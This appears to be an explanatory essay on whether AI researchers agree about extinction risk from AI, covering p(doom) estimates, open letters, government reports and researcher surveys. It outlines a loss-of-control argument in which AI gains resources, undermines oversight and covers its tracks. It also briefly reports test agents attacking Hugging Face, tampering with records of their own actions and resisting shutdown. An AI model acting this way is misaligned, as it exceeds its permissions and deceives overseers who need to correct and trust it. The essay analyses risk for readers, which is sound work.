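# Is there a consensus on extinction risk from AI, and are the researchers who doubt it open to persuasion?

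## What is the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and what would count as a consensus on it?

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence leads to the death of all humans. The concern is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI systems far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which nobody has built yet. Some of the best-known people in the field disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, says he sees no plausible way it could happen.

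### The warnings of September 2026

The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who choose sensible phrasing for the press express fear in private.

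Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the same exchange, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He rated the risk from existing models as low, and GDN Online noted that he did not explain how the killing would happen. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, wrote that developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Marks, who was posting in a personal capacity according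 to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), also said that more senior employees were more concerned.

The next day Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) described a "meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration in AI leads to catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) said he had long believed that AI would arrive fairly gradually and be made safe, which gave the warning extra weight.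 It also quoted Hinton telling the BBC that 10% for human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported that Coxon's announcement had passed 150 million views by 10 September. Three days later it had 169 million, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed much of the difference to timing, since Americans had already turned against AI data centers. He also pointed to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. This can happen with true claims as easily as with false ones, so the view count is not evidence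 for or against Coxon's claim.

The posts themselves contained very little evidence about the technology. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents or specific examples, and one of the journalists she quoted said that he had revealed no non-public information about either company. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, suggested some of the messaging could be marketing ahead of stock-market listings. That explanation fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is harder to rule out for people who stayed. The posts are decent evidence that senior staff at a leading company sincerely hold the belief, but whether it is right depends on the argument behind it.

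### Which outcome, by what route, by when

The claim changed within days as people repeated it. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, at most a little over four years away, while Hubinger's window runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his figure as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the risk is the same every year, that error more than doubles the annual risk, from about 1% (10% over ten years) to about 2.6% (10% over four years).

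The outcome also varies between versions of the claim. Extinction means that everyone dies. Existential risk is a wider category that also includes disempowerment, the usual word for outcomes where people survive but permanently and severely lose control over the future. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% has been reported as the risk of each. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gave it as the chance of extinction within three decades, while TechSpot gave it as the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans.

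Claims about extinction risk also differ in how AI would cause the harm. People could use AI to kill on a vast scale, for instance with an engineered pathogen, or AI systems could escape human control and do the harm without anyone ordering it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a much-quoted estimate of 10% to 25% that covers both. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he was estimating the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and he combined failures of the model with failures of people, organizations and nation states. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton told interviewers that only around half of existential risk from AI comes from misalignment, according to AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in *ASI existential risk*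 (2025) that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whoever or whatever wields it, and that many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. If he is right, much of the risk would remain even if the loss-of-control argument were successfully rebutted.

### What p(doom) measures

Researchers often reduce all this to one number, p(doom), an informal term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. People usually give it without a fixed definition of "doom" or a date by which it would happen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization among the possible meanings of "doom", and notes that there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

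Estimates that Christiano published in 2023 show how much the definition matters. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, of which 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes such as a more destructive war. He gave 46% to the broadest outcome, that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets these out side by side. Two people who accept all of these estimates could still give a p(doom) of 20% and 46%, because one takes "doom" to mean mass death and the other a ruined future. Neither figure is for extinction, since even "most humans" leaves survivors. Yet *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* repeats a list that credits Christiano with a 50% chance of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence.

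The press often reports the figures below together, as if they were answers to the same question. The entry for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

| Source of estimate | Figure | Outcome | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Christiano, 2026 | 4% and 15% | irreversible loss of control | one year and three years |
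| Amodei | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilization, misuse included | none given |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die, from takeover or otherwise | ten years after powerful AI |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | about 3% | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | by 2100 |

Some critics reject the numbers altogether. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has measured or calculated anything. She cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge. Hinton partly agrees. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Christiano gives percentages to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and says he has no model that would make them precise. The objection is a strong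 reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it also applies to low estimates, since an estimate of one in a million has no more data behind it than an estimate of one in ten.

### The basic argument for loss of control

Christiano's statement contains a compact version of the reasoning that worries people at the AI companies. With the last step filled in from other writers, it goes like this:

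1. AI companies automate AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. Progress then feeds on itself. Automated researchers find better training methods, which produce more and better automated researchers, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. If the loop outruns diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano believes this would produce superintelligence.
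3. The resulting systems pursue goals that nobody intended. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. An agent trained this way may end up with aims that only correlate with reward, and gaining resources, undermining oversight and covering its tracks would serve many such aims.
4. People cannot regain control, because the system is better than they are at planning, persuasion and computer security.
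5. Humans die, either because the system has other uses for the resources that keep them alive or because it treats them as a threat.

The steps rest on different kinds of evidence. Some of the support for the third step is now empirical. Nolan recounts that in the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions against real systems, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Those incidents show agents breaking limits in pursuit of a task, but not that any agent had a lasting aim of its own, and people did stop the agents. The second step is a forecast about the economics of research, and Christiano himself calls the existing evidence on it very uncertain.

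The step from losing control of AI to human extinction gets less attention than it should. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that, besides wanting resources, a superintelligence would have reason to kill people because they could build a rival. It answers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows by pointing out that the number of horses fell dramatically once there were cars. Christiano's 2023 figures suggest that these analogies only partly persuaded him. He gave a 22% probability of AI takeover, and only half of that involved most people dying. In 2026 he wrote that after a permanent loss of control "most people could die", with the emphasis on *could*.

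A chain like this also helps to explain why estimates vary so widely. Giving each of the five steps an 80% chance, given the ones before it, yields 33% overall, while giving each 50% yields 3%, so modest disagreements at each step can produce a tenfold difference. The multiplication is only a guide. Superintelligence might arrive without a sudden acceleration, for example, so rejecting the second step doesn't reduce the probability to zero. It would help to know which steps experts doubt, but few have given numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four component probabilities and reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has yet collected expert estimates of them.

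### Real, large, or urgent

A consensus on extinction risk from AI could mean at least three things: experts agree that the risk is real, on how large it is, or that reducing it deserves priority.

Agreement that the risk is real is the easiest to reach but the least informative, because a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% can both accept it. It would mean much only if a large majority of relevant experts rejected the view that the chance is too small to bother with. A consensus on the size of the risk would be far more demanding. Experts' answers to one precisely worded question, with a specified outcome and date, would have to fall within a fairly narrow range. Nothing in the table above comes close to that, but it could not show such a consensus even if one existed, because its rows answer different questions.

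How much priority people give the risk doesn't depend only on how likely they think it is. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so someone who puts the risk no higher than that may still want governments to act. People can also think the risk is larger and still give it low priority. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments on each side, records some people who think other catastrophic threats outweigh this one, and others who reason that if the danger is centuries away, later generations will be better placed to deal with it. The 2023 statement that called reducing extinction risk from AI "a global priority" gave no probability, so its signatories agreed that the risk was urgent without having to agree on how likely it was.

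Deciding who counts as a relevant expert is also difficult. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but few study long-range forecasting or how societies fail. People who study extinction risk for a living have thought hardest about the question, but many chose the job because they were already worried.

### How climate scientists' agreement was measured

Climate change is the usual model for a scientific consensus on a danger. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts of 928 papers published in scientific journals between 1993 and 2003 and listed under the keywords "global climate change". Three-quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans were causing recent warming, a quarter dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position, and none disagreed.

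John Cook and others repeated the exercise in 2013 on a much larger scale, with 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. About two-thirds expressed no view on the cause of warming. Among those that did, 97% agreed that humans are causing it, which is the source of the famous figure. The team also asked authors to rate their own papers, and again 97% of the papers that took a position agreed.

The share of papers counted as endorsing the consensus depended a good deal on the coding rules. Oreskes had counted papers on the impacts of warming, or on ways to limit it, as implicit endorsements. When Cook's team applied its stricter rules to papers from the same years, found with the same search phrase, the share endorsing fell from 75% to 28%. The rest took no position, and still none rejected the human cause. Skeptical Science, a website that Cook founded, lists nine such studies and argues that their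 agreement despite different methods makes the result robust, which seems right on the narrow question of whether humans are causing warming.

The question was narrow, though. Roy Spencer, a climate scientist skeptical of alarm about warming, objected that Oreskes had shown agreement only on the "rather benign" conclusion that humans influence the climate. TerraDaily's *Climate Consensus In Any Language* quotes him asking how large the influence is, and whether people can and should do anything about it. He was right that a count of papers on the cause of warming does not answer either question, so the 97% figure is comparable to agreement that a risk is real.

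Even that much is difficult to copy for AI. The climate studies concerned the cause of warming that had already happened, so scientists could test rival explanations, such as changes in the sun, against temperature records. They had published thousands of papers bearing on the question. Extinction by superintelligence has no past cases, and the systems in question do not exist. Most machine-learning papers never mention the subject, so a count of abstracts would find relatively few that take a position. Those few would come largely from people who study the danger because they take it seriously, and 97% agreement among them would reveal little about the field.

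Researchers can test some parts of the argument, such as how much AI speeds up AI research or whether models try to evade oversight during tests. They could come to agree on those results, as climate scientists did on temperature records. The final steps can't be tested this way, because the only decisive observation would come too late. No body of studies exists on the claim as a whole whose conclusions could be counted, so looking for a consensus means asking experts directly and looking closely at the wording they endorsed.

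## What do signed statements and official assessments show about expert agreement?

Since 2023, AI researchers and public figures have signed several warnings about advanced AI. These warnings differ considerably, and signing one commits a person only to its text. Campaigners and journalists nevertheless often cite the signatures as proof of what experts think.

### Two statements in 2023

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It came out on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed.

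The drafters made a precise request but gave vague reasons for it. They wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether people should accept floods of propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs, and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. They never used the word "extinction", so someone worried only about propaganda could sign in good conscience. Nine days later the institute explained the letter in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), but warned that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

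That May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, took the opposite approach and published a single sentence. Its *Statement on AI Risk* holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable concerns. The organizers wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day of publication. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that staff had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and that no leaders from Meta had signed.

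Anyone who signed the statement accepted that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing it deserves a lot of attention. The press release went further in its headline, which described the risk as "on scale with nuclear war", a claim about size that is not in the statement. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% could sign the statement and still disagree with the headline.

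Some researchers rejected both. Andrew Ng said he was struggling to see how AI could cause extinction. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, such as data theft and energy use. Two months earlier, the pause letter had cited one of her papers as evidence of profound risks. So even experts who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about extinction.

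### From prohibition to pace

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named early signatories ranging from Hinton to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The institute later counted more than 134,000 signatories, so most of the names reflect public support rather than expertise.

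The signatories did not all describe the demand in the same way. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers say it could well cause human extinction (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That was Russell's reason for signing, but the statement itself does not mention extinction.

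The statement also puts the burden of proof on those who say superintelligence would be safe, so disagreement among experts is a reason to keep the prohibition. Someone can therefore sign without believing that superintelligence would probably kill people, if they think nobody has yet shown that it wouldn't.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, was signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They described "a real risk" that AI development speeds up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked only for the ability to slow down, so a signatory could still think that nobody should use it yet.

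This left signatories room for quite different worries, as three of their comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI's ability to create better AI takes off to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Laura Weidinger of Google argued that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, called an American-backed effort existential for "the liberties of the free world". Only Gao's comment is plainly about survival.

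### A warning with an argument attached

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Co-authoring a paper is a larger commitment than signing a statement, because co-authors have to answer for its reasoning as well as its conclusion. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

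Much of their case rests on *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI systems do all AI research, progress would accelerate if *r* is above 1, because the growing automated workforce would outrun diminishing returns. The pace would hold steady if *r* equals 1 and slow if it is below 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

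If useful experiments need ever more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited evidence suggests that this kind of explosion can't happen, but the authors say nobody yet has the data to settle the question. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, also reports that the authors consider the outcome far from certain. They mention human extinction only as the extreme end of what losing control might lead to, alongside the "marginalization" of humanity. The paper is therefore good evidence that people at rival companies and universities find one route to disaster plausible, but it gives no figure for how likely they think the disaster is.

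It is also only partly independent of the 2023 extinction statement, which at least nine of its 22 authors had signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Horvitz. At least seven of the 20 people named at the top of *Pacing the Frontier* had signed it too. Adding the lists together would count many people twice.

### Why Steven Pinker could sign

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had published Amodei's signature in 2023, led a campaign against his company, Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, exploiting a reputation for safety while weakening its pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more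 than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

One signer was the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued for years that fears of AI wiping out humanity are misplaced. Another was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who, according to Axios, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in a statement that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

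The statement's wording lets people sign it whether or not they believe AI could escape human control. It opens by reporting that Anthropic *warns* self-improving AI could do so, and leaves open whether the warning is right. Signatories who believe the warning can condemn the company for recklessness, while those who think it is nonsense can condemn it for hypocrisy or for using fear to gain power. Pinker's signature reflects his view of Anthropic, and it would be a mistake to count it as a change of mind about extinction.

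Organizers sometimes claim more agreement than the signatures show. On the day the statement came out, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, claimed in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that "most experts believe" self-improving AI would escape our control and threaten billions of lives. The document cites no survey for this claim, and the signatures don't support it either, because the signed text contains no such claim.

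Over three and a half years, the campaigns moved from extinction to the pace of development and then to the conduct of one company. Only the May 2023 statement is about extinction. This shift doesn't mean concern has faded, given what Anthropic's researchers were saying in September 2026.

 The more likely explanation is that organizers went from naming a danger to demanding a remedy, and each remedy attracted different allies.

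### What a list of names cannot measure

The two most-cited computer scientists in the world signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so after that nobody could fairly say that only outsiders worried about it. But a list of signatures can't show how common the view is.

A signed statement doesn't show what share of researchers agree with it, because nobody decided beforehand who belonged to the field. Three hundred and fifty researchers would be 70% of a field of 500 but less than 1% of a field of 50,000. The signatories of the 2023 statement include professors of machine learning, but also a congressman, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes.

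A list of signatures also gives people no way to record disagreement. Those who did not sign may have thought the statement was wrong, but they may also have never seen it, disliked its wording or worried about their employer. Even people who agree can be unwilling to say so publicly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the employees' list from 28 July, shows that 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by then withheld their names.

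That copy also counts the signatories by employer: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dividing these by each company's headcount would give a rough rate of support, which can't be calculated from the other lists. But that rate would only measure support for pacing tools, and would only count staff who heard about the statement and felt free to sign.

Comparing lists over time can also mislead, because signatories change employers. Dawn Song signed the extinction statement in 2023 as a professor at Berkeley. In 2026 her name is near the top of *Pacing the Frontier*, and she is now a vice president of AI research at Meta. No leaders from Meta signed in 2023, so her 2026 signature could be mistaken for a change of mind among the company's leadership.

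Christopher Manning, a Stanford language-processing researcher, wrote in 2023 that "most AI people work in the quiet middle". He may have been right, but lists of signatures can't test his claim because it is about people who don't sign. Signatories may not be typical of researchers, and those who stayed silent aren't necessarily skeptics. A fair test would put the same question to a sample of researchers chosen without regard to their views, and let them answer "no". Surveys attempt this, but they have their own problems.

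### Assessments that record disagreement

Governments have sponsored reports meant to describe the state of the evidence, including where experts differ. The best known is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated people to an advisory panel. Hinton and Russell served as senior advisers, as did Arvind Narayanan, who rejects extinction forecasts as baseless. His frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group.

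According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any contributor or any government. It is therefore weak evidence of what a given contributor believes, but people who disagree deeply could work on it together because they did not have to endorse its conclusions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a kind of malfunction. According to Inside Privacy's summary, it could happen if AI systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. The report concluded that today's systems are not capable of causing it, according to Axios. Experts' views on how likely it is in future vary widely, according to the report.

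This is the clearest official statement that there is no consensus on the size of the risk. It covers only loss of control, which could lead to extinction, and doesn't give the share of experts on each side. Some of the disagreement probably comes from different expectations about progress, since the assessment says AI could plausibly plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

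The panel's reassurance about current systems is also dated. In February 2026 the panel wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By September, Chan and colleagues described AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. They also reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated on a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their own actions. Evading oversight is one of the abilities on the panel's February list. The incident falls far short of a permanent loss of control, but a panel writing today would have to discuss it.

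In July 2026, experts reached what they called a consensus on what AI safety researchers should work on. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out these priorities, which include methods for assessing the risk of losing control. Experts can agree that this risk needs research and still disagree widely about how large it is.

On 1 July, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, the news network Rudaw reported. Shein described a similar finding,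 that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause a catastrophe.

The finding is only that a guarantee is missing, so accepting it means at most agreeing that the risk is real. It is still evidence against the claim that science has ruled out the danger. The panel is not fully independent of the other efforts, because Bengio co-chairs it, chairs the International AI Safety Report, signed the 2023 extinction statement and co-wrote the September paper. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

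## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of those questioned in the newest survey of AI researchers to reach the press favored slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. He wrote that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

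Three years earlier, researchers were almost evenly split. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 675 of them which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the 2023 question didn't list stopping as an answer and asked what would make researchers optimistic rather than what anyone should do. Still, the move from about a third to more than half is large, and it fits with the number of AI company employees who asked for pacing tools in July 2026.

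But wanting to slow down, like signing the calls for a slower pace, is weak evidence of what a researcher believes about extinction. The AI Impacts surveys are still the main source for the probabilities that researchers give to the worst outcomes.

### Three wordings of one question

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey was by far the largest. AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published at six leading AI venues the previous year, and offered them $50 to take part. Its emails reached 18,459 of them, and 2,778 (15%) answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025).

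Each participant saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What the 2023 question asked for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
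| Chance that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last column in one place as the share who answered above 10% and in another as the share who answered 10% or more. The second description must be right, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median for that question could not have been exactly 10%.

Each of these questions combines extinction with outcomes that people survive, so someone who expects AI to rule over billions of living people gives the same answer as someone who expects everyone to die. The figures therefore measure existential risk, and headlines that report them as "half of researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" overstate what the participants said.

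The second row also looks inconsistent with the first. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than AI-caused extinction overall, yet its median is twice as high. Critics can fairly call this a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording, but it is smaller than it looks. People mostly answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or more. That share was 47% in the first row and 51% in the second, and with groups of this size, a four-point gap could well be chance.

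Another question, which nearly all participants answered, shows a larger framing effect. Participants had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome 9% on average, with a median of 5%, and 38% of them gave it 10% or more. This outcome is at least as broad as the one in the table, and participants were assuming the technology arrives, so the average should be higher than 16.2%. It is little more than half that, probably because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes leave less for the worst.

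Grace and colleagues reply that they varied the wording to measure such effects, and that the answers were mostly consistent, with medians of 5% or 10% throughout. They also concede that if small changes in wording move the answers a lot, even the combined answer to any one question is an unreliable guide to the truth. It therefore seems right to read the numbers as evidence that the typical researcher's estimate is somewhere around 5% to 10%, and to disregard the difference between 14% and 16%.

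### Agreement that the risk is real

The same data partly show whether researchers agree that the risk is real. Asked about long-run outcomes, 64% of participants gave both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome a probability above zero. So at least 64% think an extremely bad outcome is possible, and 58% put its probability at 5% or more. These are solid majorities, but far below the 97% agreement among climate papers.

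Survey results also depend on the claim researchers are asked to judge. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Michael and others of people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These researchers work on language technology, the branch of AI behind today's chatbots, and most rejected a claim that is weaker than extinction in one respect, since a nuclear war would leave survivors. But someone who puts the chance at 3% can reasonably say that it isn't "plausible", and would still count as accepting a non-zero risk if asked for a number.

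Researchers can be optimistic about AI overall and still see a substantial risk. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where society will end up with AI, and 17% were pessimistic. AI Impacts found that 48% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

### What changed between 2016 and 2023

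In all three AI Impacts surveys, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. This is surprising because researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner over the same fourteen months. Their combined forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of machines that outdo people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and the statement on extinction risk both came out between the two surveys.

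The 2022 figures come from only 559 people at two conferences, which could be part of the explanation. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but that probably isn't the cause, because participants from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else. Researchers may also have found the new chatbots reassuringly obedient. Either way, the results from these two years don't support the idea that researchers become more frightened as the technology gets closer.

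The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. That is a consensus of a sort, but a researcher who dismisses extinction entirely could still want more safety research, because the survey's definition included making models easier to interpret and, for half of the 2023 participants, reducing bias.

Newer answers to these questions exist but have been slow to appear. In July 2025, Katja Grace told a forum user looking for them that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon" (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), but as of January 2026 AI Impacts did not list them on its blog. The figures that people quote most often in 2026 are therefore three years old. Later estimates have to come from forecasting panels. Experts on one such panel, in the Forecasting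 Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, attributed about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if capabilities advance rapidly.

### Why the average is three times the typical answer

In the first row of the table, the mean is more than three times the median. A small example shows how that happens. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities, in percent:

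0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 90

The median is 5, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 18.3, the sum of 183 divided by ten. The two most worried people contribute 140 of those 183 points. If the last person changed their answer from 90 to 30, the mean would drop to 12.3 and the median would stay at 5.

A journalist could correctly report from these ten answers that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, that the average estimate is 18%, or that four in ten researchers put the risk at 10% or more. Campaigners tend to prefer the last two figures, and skeptics the first.

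The median better describes ordinary opinion in the field, but there is a case for using the mean when deciding what to do. Someone who has no idea which of the ten is right, and so gives each an equal chance, gets an overall probability of 18.3%. Someone who would insure against a risk of that size shouldn't be put off by a median of 5%. The mean's weakness is that it depends heavily on the highest answers, and some people who write "50" may only mean that they have no idea.

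Neither figure measures how much people disagree. The median would also be 5% if all ten had answered 5%, and that would be a consensus on the size of the risk. The answers in 2023 were far more like the example, ranging from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism.

### What researchers name when nobody suggests an answer

A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The team's own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not".

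This finding and the AI Impacts results can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A researcher who gives a 10% chance to human extinction some day, and is nearly certain that faked videos will disrupt the next election, may well write about the videos when asked for her greatest worry. In a group of 100 researchers, 47 could put existential risk at 10% or more while only three name it as their greatest worry. Answers to the UCL question don't show whether the other researchers rank extinction second or think the idea is nonsense.

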